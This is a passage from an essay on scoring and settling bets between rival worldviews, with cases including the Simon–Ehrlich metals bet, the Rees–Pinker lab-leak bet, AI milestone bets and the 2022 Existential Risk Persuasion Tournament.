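Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, used rain forecasts for Brussels to compare two methods of correcting the output of weather models. By 2012 they had good evidence that one method was better. The evidence was no longer good enough from late 2012 to late 2015, but it was again in 2016. Someone who favored that method could therefore make the evidence look good by choosing which year to end the comparison.

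Ordinary statistical tests produce too many false positives if researchers check the results as they come in and stop when they see a significant difference. A test at the 5 percent level should wrongly find a difference 5 percent of the time if the researcher decides beforehand how much data to collect. Henzi and Ziegel simulated researchers who planned to compare two forecasters on 600 events but also looked at the results after 150, 300 and 450, and stopped if they saw a significant difference. These simulated researchers wrongly found a difference 12 percent of the time.

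Likelihood ratios limit the chance that a false view will build a large lead by luck. Suppose Ben is right and jumps come in 5 percent of periods. Ann will still take the lead if a jump comes within the first ten periods, which has a 40 percent chance, so a small lead at a well-chosen moment means very little. But a false view has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10 to 1 against the true one, and at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100 to 1. This limit, already mentioned as a reason to prefer the log score, is Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939.

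The proof is easiest to follow with money. Ann starts with $1 and bets all of it in every period, at odds that are fair if Ben is right. A jump multiplies her money by 0.15 ÷ 0.05, or 3, and a quiet period multiplies it by 0.85 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.89, so her money equals her likelihood ratio over Ben. If Ben is right, the average factor is 1, as Turing noticed, so on average she neither gains nor loses, whatever rule she uses to decide when to stop. Suppose she plans to stop as soon as she has $10. If her chance of getting there were greater than 1 in 10, she would finish with more than $1 on average, because her money can't fall below zero. The bets are fair, so her chance is at most 1 in 10.

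The true chance is usually lower than the limit. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that a bettor who wins in steps tends to overshoot the target. Ann's money can triple in one step, so she could have as much as $30 when she first passes $10, and her chance of ever reaching $10 is between 1 in 30 and 1 in 10.

The statistician Glenn Shafer proposed in 2021 that researchers report evidence as the factor by which someone betting against a hypothesis would have multiplied their money. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) does this for models of nerve cells. A researcher can reject the simpler model at the usual 5 percent level as soon as the imaginary bettor has turned $1 into $20, however many rounds that took.

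Ville's inequality does not justify redesigning later experiments or bets in the light of earlier results, and *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) calls it careless to cite the theorem for that purpose. Ann and Ben may add new questions as they go along, but only under the further rule that they fix the odds on each new question before anyone knows the answer.

### What if both forecasters are wrong?

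Ville's inequality limits the chance that a false view ever gets far ahead of the true one, but perhaps neither view is true. If jumps really come in 8 percent of periods, Ann and Ben are both wrong, and Ben will slowly pull ahead because he is less wrong. An onlooker then wants to know who forecasts better.

Henzi and Ziegel test whether one forecaster is better than another without assuming that either has the right probabilities. Under the log score, Ben is at least as good as Ann whenever the true chance of a jump is 9.2 percent or less. Ann therefore has to beat a forecast of 9.2 percent, as well as Ben's 5 percent, to be shown to be better. A jump now multiplies her evidence by 0.15 ÷ 0.092, which is worth 0.71 bit instead of 1.58. If the true rate is 15 percent, the odds in her favour are expected to reach 10 to 1 after about 133 periods, compared with only 33 if the onlooker knows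 that one of the two must be right. In most debates about worldviews, people use the faster calculation without showing that one side must be right.

Their test has a weakness that matters for comparing worldviews. It starts from the hypothesis that one forecaster is at least as good as the other in every period, so strong evidence against that hypothesis may show only that the forecaster was sometimes worse. Choe and Ramdas imagine someone who forecasts slightly better than a rival on Sundays and far worse on every other day. With enough data, the test will reject the claim that the rival is always at least as good. That result is correct but unhelpful, because the rival is the better forecaster overall.

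Their own method estimates the average difference between two forecasters' scores so far, with a margin of error that stays valid no matter when anyone checks it. It makes no assumptions about how the events come about, but it needs a score with a worst possible value. The log score has none, so they use a rescaled version of it. They tried the method on 25,165 American baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing the bookmakers' odds with the forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight. The bookmakers were better by somewhere between 0.0006 and 0.0027 points of Brier score per game, and this became clear only after about 10,000 games.

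Nobody will ever settle 10,000 bets on AI takeoff, so the difference in skill between Christiano and Yudkowsky would have had to be much larger than the one between FiveThirtyEight and the bookmakers to show up in their record.

### Which events go into the total?

The choice of cases distorts bets on the future too, even when nobody is cheating. EfficientZero came up in the conversation because it looked like a jump, whereas nobody would have posted a paper that improved on the previous best by 1 percent.

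Suppose Ben is exactly right, and of 100 periods, five have jumps and 95 are quiet. Ben leads by 7.3 bits if every period is counted. But if people discuss and score every jump and only half of the quiet periods, Ann leads by 0.3 bit, even though each score is correct. Christiano was therefore right to insist on counting the points he earned from unsurprising results. He told Yudkowsky to weigh the surprising results against all the papers in which people "just make modest progress".

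Henzi and Ziegel, like Choe and Ramdas, conclude that events are selected fairly only if the reason for including each one is known before its outcome. Comparing two weather forecasters only on weekdays is fair, as is comparing them only on days when at least one of them gives a 50 percent chance of heavy rain. Comparing them only on days when heavy rain fell is unfair, because it rewards whoever predicts heavy rain more often. For AI, a fair rule might be to score every new result on a fixed list of benchmarks, or the first paper announced each Monday. Scoring only the results that people argued about would be unfair, because the arguments start after the results are known.

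Yudkowsky behaved better than the arithmetic might suggest. In October he had posted a finding that he called an "iota of evidence" for Christiano over himself. Christiano thought it was good for people to flag results that might matter without staking much on them. This informal habit keeps the conversation honest, but people still choose which results to flag by how interesting they are, so the uninteresting ones are left out even when everyone acts in good faith.

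### Ten years of metal prices

The most famous bet between worldviews shows how much a bet's result can depend on the years it covers. The biologist Paul Ehrlich had warned since the 1960s that a growing population would run short of food and raw materials. The economist Julian Simon thought human ingenuity would make resources cheaper. In 1980 Simon offered to bet that the inflation-adjusted price of any raw material would fall by any date more than a year away.

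Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a ten-year term. On paper they bought $200 worth of each metal. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000, adjusted for inflation, in September 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

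The terms were fair to Ehrlich, who had chosen both the metals and the period. But the five prices fell partly for the same reasons. The bet began after a decade of soaring commodity prices, and the recession of the early 1980s cut demand for all the metals. Other causes affected only one metal, such as the collapse of an international tin cartel in 1985. The bet should therefore count for more than a bet on one metal, but for much less than five separate bets.

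In 2010 the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski replayed the bet for the ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won roughly 60 percent of them. The end date also matters. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that if the original bet had run until 2011, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals.

This makes Simon look lucky, but it is weaker evidence for Ehrlich than it seems. Neither man gave a probability, so suppose Simon put the chance of prices falling in any decade at 75 percent and Ehrlich put it at 25 percent. Each decade is then worth 1.58 bits to whoever wins it. The bet can be replayed over about a hundred ten-year periods. If Ehrlich wins 60 of them and Simon 40, simple addition puts Ehrlich 32 bits ahead, at odds of more than three billion to one. But these periods overlap. The one from 1950 to 1960 shares nine of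 its ten years with the one from 1951 to 1961, and the century contains only about ten separate decades. If Ehrlich wins six of those and Simon four, Ehrlich leads by 3.2 bits, or 9 to 1, and even that treats neighbouring decades as unrelated.

Counting wins also ignores their size. Metal prices could rise a little in six decades out of ten, fall steeply in the other four, and finish the century lower than they began. Ehrlich would then win more of the yes-or-no bets, even though Simon would be right about the long run.

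Simon wanted to bet again, and in 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered to bet him $1,000 on each of 15 trends that they expected to continue for ten years. The first three were a warmer world, more carbon dioxide in the air, and more nitrous oxide in the air. Simon refused the whole list because he had always predicted that people's lives would improve, and most of the trends did not measure that. He said it was as if he had predicted that athletes would run faster at the next Olympics and his opponents would bet only on the condition of the track.

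## What happens when a bet has no clean outcome?

Simon and Ehrlich could settle their bet by looking up the prices of tin and other metals. Bets on catastrophe often lack such a number. People may never find out what happened, or the world may change so much that the wording of the bet no longer fits it. Only part of the predicted event may occur. Sometimes one side can win only when it is too late to benefit.

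### The bet on a million casualties

Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, bet on the website Long Bets that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The casualties had to occur within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. By bioerror he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017, with $400 going to charity. Pinker argued that few people want senseless destruction and that fewer still have the skill to engineer a deadly virus. Rees, who hoped to lose, thought that one disaster could wipe out years of gradual gains.

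The bettors had prepared for a dispute over casualty numbers. The terms, which Bob Ostertag quotes on his blog, use the highest figure from three named health bodies, ideally including everyone who needed hospital treatment. Covid-19 easily passed the threshold of a million casualties. But the bet excluded natural pandemics, and Pinker would not have accepted it otherwise. The winner therefore depended on whether the virus had spread from animals or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and the terms included no way to decide that.

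In January 2021 most experts thought the virus had come from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner, but he and Rees agreed by email to wait. In their joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), they warned that they might never be able to settle the bet.

In 2022 Rees and Pinker borrowed a test from the Metaculus question *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020). Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 listed public health agencies had said that the virus more likely than not came from a laboratory. In *Betting men*, a letter to the Spectator, Pinker (2024) called the original bet "too-vague-to-settle" and said that the new test supplied the criterion and deadline it lacked. The agencies made no such statement, so the question resolved to no and Pinker won.

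The science writer Matt Ridley, who believes the virus escaped from a laboratory, had gone through the list a few weeks earlier and predicted this. Most of the agencies had no view and no reason to announce one, China's was not going to accuse a Chinese laboratory, and Public Health England no longer existed. Ridley also asked both men what they thought had happened. Rees said the odds had tilted towards a laboratory, and Pinker put the probability of a laboratory origin at 0.6. Pinker won the bet, but by his own estimate he would probably have lost it if anyone had known the facts.

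His win is almost no evidence about where the virus came from. Suppose two agencies had a 3 percent chance of speaking up if the virus had escaped from a laboratory, and a 0.5 percent chance if it had not. Their silence then favours an animal origin by 0.04 bits.

A different list could have produced a different winner. By the end of 2024, the FBI and the US Department of Energy leaned towards a laboratory, while four other American agencies leaned towards an animal, according to the official memo quoted in Hart's *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter article that favours the laboratory explanation. If Rees and Pinker had listed those six agencies, Rees would have won under the same two-agency rule, but Pinker under a majority vote.

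Waiting longer would not have settled the question of COVID's origin so far. In 2026, most members of a World Health Organization advisory group wrote in Nature that the published evidence mostly supports an animal origin, but that nobody can be certain without more data. In *WHO wordplay on COVID origins*, Wain-Hobson criticizes even that conclusion as premature. According to ETV Bharat's *WHO Calls On All Nations To Share Evidence To Unearth Origin* (2026), China has still not supplied crucial details about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets and the work done in its laboratories.

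#### Other ways to settle the same question

People have tried several ways to settle bets on whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. *Practically-A-Book Review* describes a debate in which each side staked $100,000 and the two sides together paid each judge $5,000. The Manifold market *Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?* will resolve when its creator is about 98 percent sure, which may take many years. Metaculus' *Will any body of the US federal government conclude that COVID-19 originated* (2021) relied on a government verdict and resolved as ambiguous. The FBI had leaned towards a laboratory origin that year with moderate confidence, and it is hard to say whether that counts as a conclusion.

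The blogger Scott Alexander used a poll of superforecasters to settle a bet. In *Open Thread 446* he revealed that he had won $250,000 by betting that two years of new evidence would not turn them towards the laboratory explanation of the virus's origin. He had kept the terms secret to avoid influencing the result. He admitted that he was betting at least as much on people's reluctance to change their minds as on where the virus came from.

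A bet that relies on official announcements works better when the officials would be eager to make them. IBTimes UK's *Sceptic Michael Shermer Reportedly Bets That 'Extraterrestrials Will Not Be Confirmed'* (2026) reports that Shermer has bet $1,000 that NASA, the National Science Foundation and the American Astronomical Society will not confirm extraterrestrial intelligence by the end of 2030. Officials at any of them would want to announce such a discovery, so their silence would be much stronger evidence than the health agencies' silence.

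### When the words stop fitting

Robin Hanson and Joshua Fox bet on which kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad human-level ability, will dominate humans first. Hanson wins if it derives from emulations, which are computer copies of human brains, and Fox wins if it does not. They will judge the bet when AGIs control more computing power than ordinary humans do, counting human brains as computers.

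Fox and Hanson saw that the terms of their bet might mean little by the time it was settled. They agreed to cancel it if, for example, nobody can tell whether a machine is an emulation or which devices control which others, but they promised to tolerate modest ambiguity. A few days later they agreed to decide borderline cases by whether the AI is closer to a copy of the cell connections in one particular brain or to the general algorithms in AI journals of the time. Today's language models are much closer to those algorithms, so if their successors take over, Fox should win without a dispute over cancellation.

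Forecasters need to know whether a hybrid outcome cancels the bet or goes to the closer side, because the two rules can give quite different probabilities. Suppose Ann gives a 10 percent chance to clear emulations, 50 percent to clear non-emulations and 40 percent to hybrids. If hybrids cancel the bet, her probability that Hanson wins is 10 out of the remaining 60, or about 17 percent. If judges would instead award half of the hybrid cases to each side, it is 30 percent.

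A cancelled bet can also leave a good forecast without credit. If Ben gave hybrids only 5 percent and hybrids arrive, Ann deserves 3 bits for having expected them, but the cancelled bet gives her nothing. Ann and Ben can avoid this by treating cancellation as an outcome and giving it a probability too.

Another danger is that whoever is losing will claim that the terms make little sense. A clause that settles a specific ambiguity in advance leaves less room for this. Five people, including the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Benjamin Moll, give a good example in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Their bet is on whether US output per person, adjusted for inflation, will rise at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year, by the end of 2033. They agreed that if official statistics ever include AI systems in the population, they will count only the humans.

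### Two milestones out of seven

In April 2022, somebody posted a warning that AI had a more than 30 percent chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu responded by offering to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven milestones would happen by a given date, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They offered even odds for the start of 2026, or 3 to 1 in their own favour for the start of 2030.

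Three of the milestones were test scores: over 80 percent in every subject of the MMLU exam, over 90 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems without a calculator, and over 80 percent on hard programming problems. The others were a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, a training run costing about $1 billion, a robot that could reliably do the dishes, and a Tesla that drove itself with less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

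Two people took the offer. Matthew Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Tamay Besiroglu in December, more than two years before the earlier deadline. Barnett didn't think he had strictly lost yet, but he expected to lose and thought he could now win only on a technicality. He later called the bet a bad one even for someone who expected AGI to take a long time. For instance, anyone can score 25 percent on the MMLU exam by guessing, so 80 percent is less impressive than it sounds.

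The milestones only partly represented the danger people were arguing about, and both sides noticed. One reader objected that an AI could take over every country without being able to wash a dish. Barnett thought there was a huge gap between doing well on a few benchmarks and reshaping the economy, so he could lose the bet and still consider the original warning exaggerated. The odds also fitted the argument poorly. Only someone more than 75 percent sure that two milestones would be met should have taken the 2030 version, but the warning had given only a 30 percent chance of something much more drastic.

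Counting "two or more" as a win also discards most of the information in the milestones. Suppose the seven milestones are independent, and Ann gives each a 40 percent chance while Ben gives each 15 percent. Ann then gives an 84 percent chance that at least two happen, and Ben gives 28 percent.

| Milestones reached | Score on "two or more" | Score on each milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ben gains 2.2 bits | Ben gains 3.5 bits |
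| 1 | Ben gains 2.2 bits | Ben gains 1.6 bits |
| 2 | Ann gains 1.6 bits | Ann gains 0.3 bit |
| 4 | Ann gains 1.6 bits | Ann gains 4.2 bits |
| 7 | Ann gains 1.6 bits | Ann gains 9.9 bits |

On the single question, the second milestone changes the score by 3.7 bits and the next five don't change it. Scoring each milestone separately is better, but advances in AI tend to improve results on several tests at once, so the largest scores in the last column are too high.

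Barnett and Besiroglu wrote careful rules for partial success. In a dispute about the robot, they would email the first author of the research to ask whether it met the conditions. If they had to adjust the cost of an old training run for falling prices, they would use whichever method favoured their opponent, which is a good habit for whoever drafts the terms. The Tesla milestone was weaker because it needed error rates that only Tesla could publish, so a car could have met the standard without anyone winning the bet.

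### Paid just before the end

Christiano's proposed bet on four years of fast growth before 2045 had a different defect, because Yudkowsky could hardly win it before that year unless the world was ending. In the discussion under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano considered dropping the deadline, which would have raised his probability of the growth happening but made it even harder for Yudkowsky to win. He also considered a higher growth threshold, but that would have lowered his probability, and he expected to learn more from disagreements about more likely events.

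The yes-or-no form has another flaw, which shows up when the end of the world is listed as a separate outcome. All the numbers in this table are hypothetical except Christiano's 25 percent.

| What comes first | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Yes-or-no score | Three-way score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | 25% | 5% | Christiano gains 2.3 bits | Christiano gains 2.3 bits |
| The end of the world | 10% | 60% | Yudkowsky gains 0.3 bit | Yudkowsky gains 2.6 bits |
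| 2045, with neither | 65% | 35% | Yudkowsky gains 0.3 bit | Christiano gains 0.9 bit |

If people are still alive in 2045 and the growth hasn't happened, the yes-or-no bet rewards Yudkowsky, even though he expected to be dead. The three-way version corrects this, but it still awards him his 2.6 bits in the case where nobody is alive to count them.

To win anything sooner, Yudkowsky would need a bet on something that people can observe along the way. Fox suggests betting on how people will bet in the future, when they are closer to the event and presumably know more. For example, Christiano and Yudkowsky could agree to ask a fixed panel in 2035 how likely AI is to kill everyone by 2045. Yudkowsky would win if the answer was above some threshold. Alexander's poll worked in much the same way, and this bet would share its weakness, since Christiano would win whatever happened to AI if the panelists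 were stubborn. The panel also wouldn't help if the catastrophe came without warning.

### Resolving to a probability

When the facts stay in dispute, Ann and Ben don't have to choose between yes, no and cancelling. They can let a judge say how likely it is that the event happened. If Ann's forecast was *a*, Ben's was *b* and the judge's probability is *q*, Ann's gain is

q log(a/b) + (1 − q) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

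Ann's score is the average of what she would score for a yes and for a no, weighted by the judge's probabilities. If she forecast 60 percent and her opponent forecast 20 percent, she would gain 1.58 bits from a yes and lose 1 bit from a no. If *q*, the judge's probability of a yes, is one half, she gains 0.79 − 0.5, or 0.29 bit.

Setting *q* to one half favours Ann because it is closer to her forecast than to Ben's. They tie when *q* is about 39 percent. If Rees had said 60 percent in 2017 and Pinker 20 percent, Rees would gain 0.55 bit using Pinker's own later estimate of a 60 percent chance of a laboratory accident. Pinker would gain 0.48 bit if a judge put that chance at 20 percent.

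The judge should therefore have no stake in the result and should not see the forecasts. Ann gains another quarter of a bit for every ten percentage points she can talk the judge up. It is safer to appoint several judges before the event, have each write down a number privately, and use the median, so one partisan cannot move the result far. A market price is a poor substitute, because a bettor with enough at stake can push it. Metaculus ran a question on whether a market price would finish outside the range from 28 to 68 percent, *Will the Manifold market "Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?"* (2025), but eventually annulled it.

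Honest judges can distort forecasts too. If Ann knows that these judges say "one half" whenever experts disagree, she can expect to score best by forecasting close to 50 percent for a controversial event, whatever she believes about it.

The formula can also award points when nobody has learned anything. Suppose Ann said 20 percent and Ben 1 percent. An onlooker who trusts them equally starts at 10.5 percent. If investigators find nothing and the judge also says 10.5 percent, the formula gives Ann 0.18 bit, though by Bayes' rule she has earned none. Cancelling the bet is fairer when an inquiry turns up nothing. The formula works better when there is real but incomplete evidence. In the example with forecasts of 60 and 20 percent, the same onlooker would start at 40 percent. Evidence that raised this to 50 percent would earn Ann 0.24 bit by Bayes' rule, close to the formula's 0.29.

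When an event partly happened, a judge should score its parts separately instead of using *q*. If three of seven milestones came true, for example, nobody is uncertain about any of the seven.

### Why the money can disagree with the points

The agreed odds determine a bet's payout, as with Ann's 45-cent ticket, but not how many Bayes points each side earns. MacAskill put up $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, which implies a 20 percent chance of explosive growth. If the growth comes, MacAskill wins $40,000 for charity whether he thought it 25 percent likely or 60. But if Moll's probability was 5 percent, MacAskill would earn 2.3 bits if his own was 25 percent and 3.6 bits if it was 60. The written terms include neither man's probability, so the points can't be calculated from them alone.

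Rees and Pinker had even less choice of odds, because Long Bets requires equal stakes. It also invests the stakes cautiously and keeps half of the growth. Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, assumes that the fund returns 3 percent a year and shares return 7 percent. On those figures, a donor who only wants to raise money needs to be 56 percent sure of winning for a three-year bet to be worthwhile, and a bet longer than about 18 years isn't worthwhile even if the donor is certain to win. Someone who makes such a bet probably wants to make a public point, and the stake is weak evidence of how sure they are.

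When judges resolve a bet to a probability, one person can win the money while the other wins the points. Ann gives an event a 60 percent chance and Ben gives it 20 percent. Ann pays Ben 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happened. The judges settle on 45 percent, so the ticket pays 45 cents and Ann loses 5 cents. But she outscores Ben by 0.16 bit, because 45 percent is above the probability at which their forecasts would score equally.

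### Rules for drafting a bet

1. Each side writes down a probability for the exact wording, as well as agreeing the odds.
2. If the bet depends on a cause, such as an accident rather than an act of nature, the terms say who will determine the cause and by when.
3. The deciding source should have both the information and a reason to publish it. The terms also say what its silence means.
4. The terms fix the data series, the date and a rule for close calls. In the explosive growth bet, a first figure between 14.5 and 15.5 percent means waiting for the government's third estimate, and later revisions don't reopen a settled bet.
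5. The bettors list the specific changes that would cancel the bet, and give cancellation a probability of its own.
6. They score the parts of a compound event separately, and group those that are likely to happen together.
7. If one side expects the world to end, that outcome gets its own probability, and the bettors agree on earlier dates at which that side could gain something.
8. They name the judges, and substitutes for them, at the start. MacAskill, Moll and the others left their arbiter to be chosen later, when both sides may already know which candidate would favour them.

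## Do short-term forecasting records say who is right about catastrophe?

When no bet on catastrophe can pay off in time, an onlooker can still compare how well each side has forecast other things. If Ann has forecast elections and oil prices better than Ben for years, her view of extinction may deserve more trust than his, provided that skill at short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. The Forecasting Research Institute collected both kinds of forecast from the same people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022.

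### The tournament of 2022

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists, 32 of them in AI. They forecast alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, and later argued with members of the other group. The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which treats the results as the gold standard for estimating biological risks.

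A catastrophe meant an event that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The medians for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and those for AI come from a post by the institute and Rose Hadshar.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in the field |
|---|---|---|
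| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The groups were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, but in bits their gap on extinction from nuclear war (2.9) was almost as wide as their gap on extinction from AI (3.0). People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to do so for the others, so part of the disagreement was probably about how fragile the world is.

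Waiting until 2100 would hardly help settle who is right, because if AI has not wiped out humanity by then, the superforecasters will gain only 0.04 bits on the specialists. The blogger Scott Alexander made the same point in *The Extinction Tournament* on Astral Codex Ten, and thought the participants were smart enough to see it.

The smallest estimates are also somewhat suspect. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimated probability of extinction by six orders of magnitude, or about 20 bits. One of its employees guessed that the wording affected tournament participants less, because specialists already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is probably right, but even an effect of 2 bits, a tenth as large, would equal two thirds of the gap between the groups.

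### Why did so few people change their minds?

Four months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were ideal Bayesians, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they can't be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for decades. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

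A pattern of extreme long-range forecasts is weak evidence of bias, because some worldviews imply such forecasts. Yudkowsky expects fairly ordinary years followed by a sudden end, so he would have made them however carefully he had thought. Misjudging other people's views is harder to explain this way.

Participants gave more mundane explanations. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, complained that the arguments were spread too thinly over 59 questions. He would have preferred to concentrate on how suddenly AI might surpass human ability. Many other superforecasters saw recent progress as another round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He also didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. Another participant said that everyone had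 been working for months by the time the two kinds of forecaster met, and that nobody was required to post anything at that stage.

The specialists may not have been typical of their fields either. About 42 percent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks seriously, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. A reader of the tournament report noted that 51 percent of the specialists had dropped out, versus 19 percent of the superforecasters, and suspected that the specialists who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

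### The first answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved (apparently counting each date as a separate question). Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be luck. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

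Neither group forecast especially well, however. Individual participants failed to beat a simple program that predicted no change, or another that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the program that extended the trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities, or unlikely events that did not happen, so insight could do little to improve a forecast.

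Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened on three AI benchmarks and at the Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists | Specialists' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 bits |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 bits |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 bits |
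| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 bits |

Adding up the four results puts the specialists 6 bits ahead, at odds of 65 to 1. But the results probably share a cause, general progress in language models, so the specialists deserve little more than the 1 to 2 bits they would get from a single question. Even the specialists were more pessimistic about the Olympiad than Yudkowsky, and about as pessimistic as Christiano.

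The superforecasters came closer on climate technology, though both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. A group that expects technology to advance quickly will do well on AI questions and badly on hydrogen questions, so its overall score depends on how many of each the organisers asked.

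### What can 38 questions show?

The institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Thirty-eight questions are too few to establish that good forecasters have no particular view about extinction.

Suppose Ann gets 75 percent of yes-or-no questions right in the long run and Ben gets 65 percent, with their mistakes independent. Over 38 questions, Ann should finish about four ahead, but Ben will still match or beat her about one time in five. A score from so few questions reflects luck as well as skill, and the luck hides any relation between skill and beliefs.

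If half the variation in people's scores is luck, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and worry will appear as about 0.14. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the study would miss this one more than half the time. It would almost certainly have detected a true correlation of 0.5. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that the best forecasters are nearly all calm about extinction, or nearly all alarmed, but it is compatible with a modest tendency either way.

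More questions of the same kind might not help much. The tournament report found surprisingly high agreement between the people most and least worried about AI on 45 shorter-run indicators, and answers to questions they agree on cannot be evidence for either side. The institute's later adversarial collaboration had the same problem.

Forecasters would still largely disagree about extinction if they all agreed that powerful AI was coming. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median for extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent when told to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070. AI specialists raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent. The gap between the two groups shrank from about 3.2 bits to 2.6, so most of their disagreement was about what such an AI would do.

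The next large batch of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and specialists 9 percent, so a yes would favor the specialists by 3.2 bits and a no would favor the superforecasters by 0.12 bits. The Forecasting Research Institute has also announced a panel of experts who will forecast AI progress repeatedly. Unlike a single tournament, repeated forecasts would show how people respond to surprises.

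### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Waiting until 2100 to pay people for accurate forecasts about that year is impractical. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose paying forecasters for predicting other good forecasters' answers instead. An organiser recruits people with strong records and splits them into two groups that do not communicate. Each person earns more the closer her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to work hard and honestly, her best guess at their answer should also be her best guess at the truth.

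Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other will not necessarily do honest work. Suppose three people must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that at least one forecaster always does the work, that the others know this, and that everyone who does the work expects the rest to reach the same answer. The last assumption does not hold for people with different worldviews.

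The paper's mathematical model shows what happens then. A forecaster loses satisfaction as her answer moves away from the truth, and loses money as it moves away from the average answer. Her best forecast is

(*a* × her estimate of the truth + *b* × the average she expects) ÷ (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is how much she cares about the truth and *b* is how much she cares about the prize. Karger and colleagues assume that she has no information about others beyond her own research, so both estimates are the same and she reports honestly. But suppose Ann thinks extinction has a 10 percent chance, expects an average answer of 2 percent, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. She will say 4 percent.

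#### Does it work?

Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices, for the end of that month. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, and a second competed to match a panel of superforecasters. A third entered a lottery in which their answers didn't affect their chance of winning. On the main measure, the group paid to match the panel was as accurate as the group paid for accuracy, and both did better than the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the group paid to match the panel did slightly worse than the group paid for accuracy.

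This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring gets people to make an effort. It is much weaker evidence about forecasts for 2100, because anyone could look up the oil price in early June and expect both the superforecasters' forecasts and the real price to stay near it.

The second study was closer to the intended use. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid if the government immediately imposed each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Asking about immediate action avoids the confounding in conditional bets, because forecasters don't have to consider why a government would choose the policy. The teams never communicated but ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83.

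The teams also agreed on numbers that were much too low. Their combined median for American deaths was 280,000 in 2020, when almost 379,000 people died, and 110,212 in 2021, when almost 317,000 had died by the end of September. Reciprocal scoring would have given them good scores for making the same mistake. Their ranking of the policies could still be right, and later research supported parts of it, but their agreement was poor evidence of accuracy.

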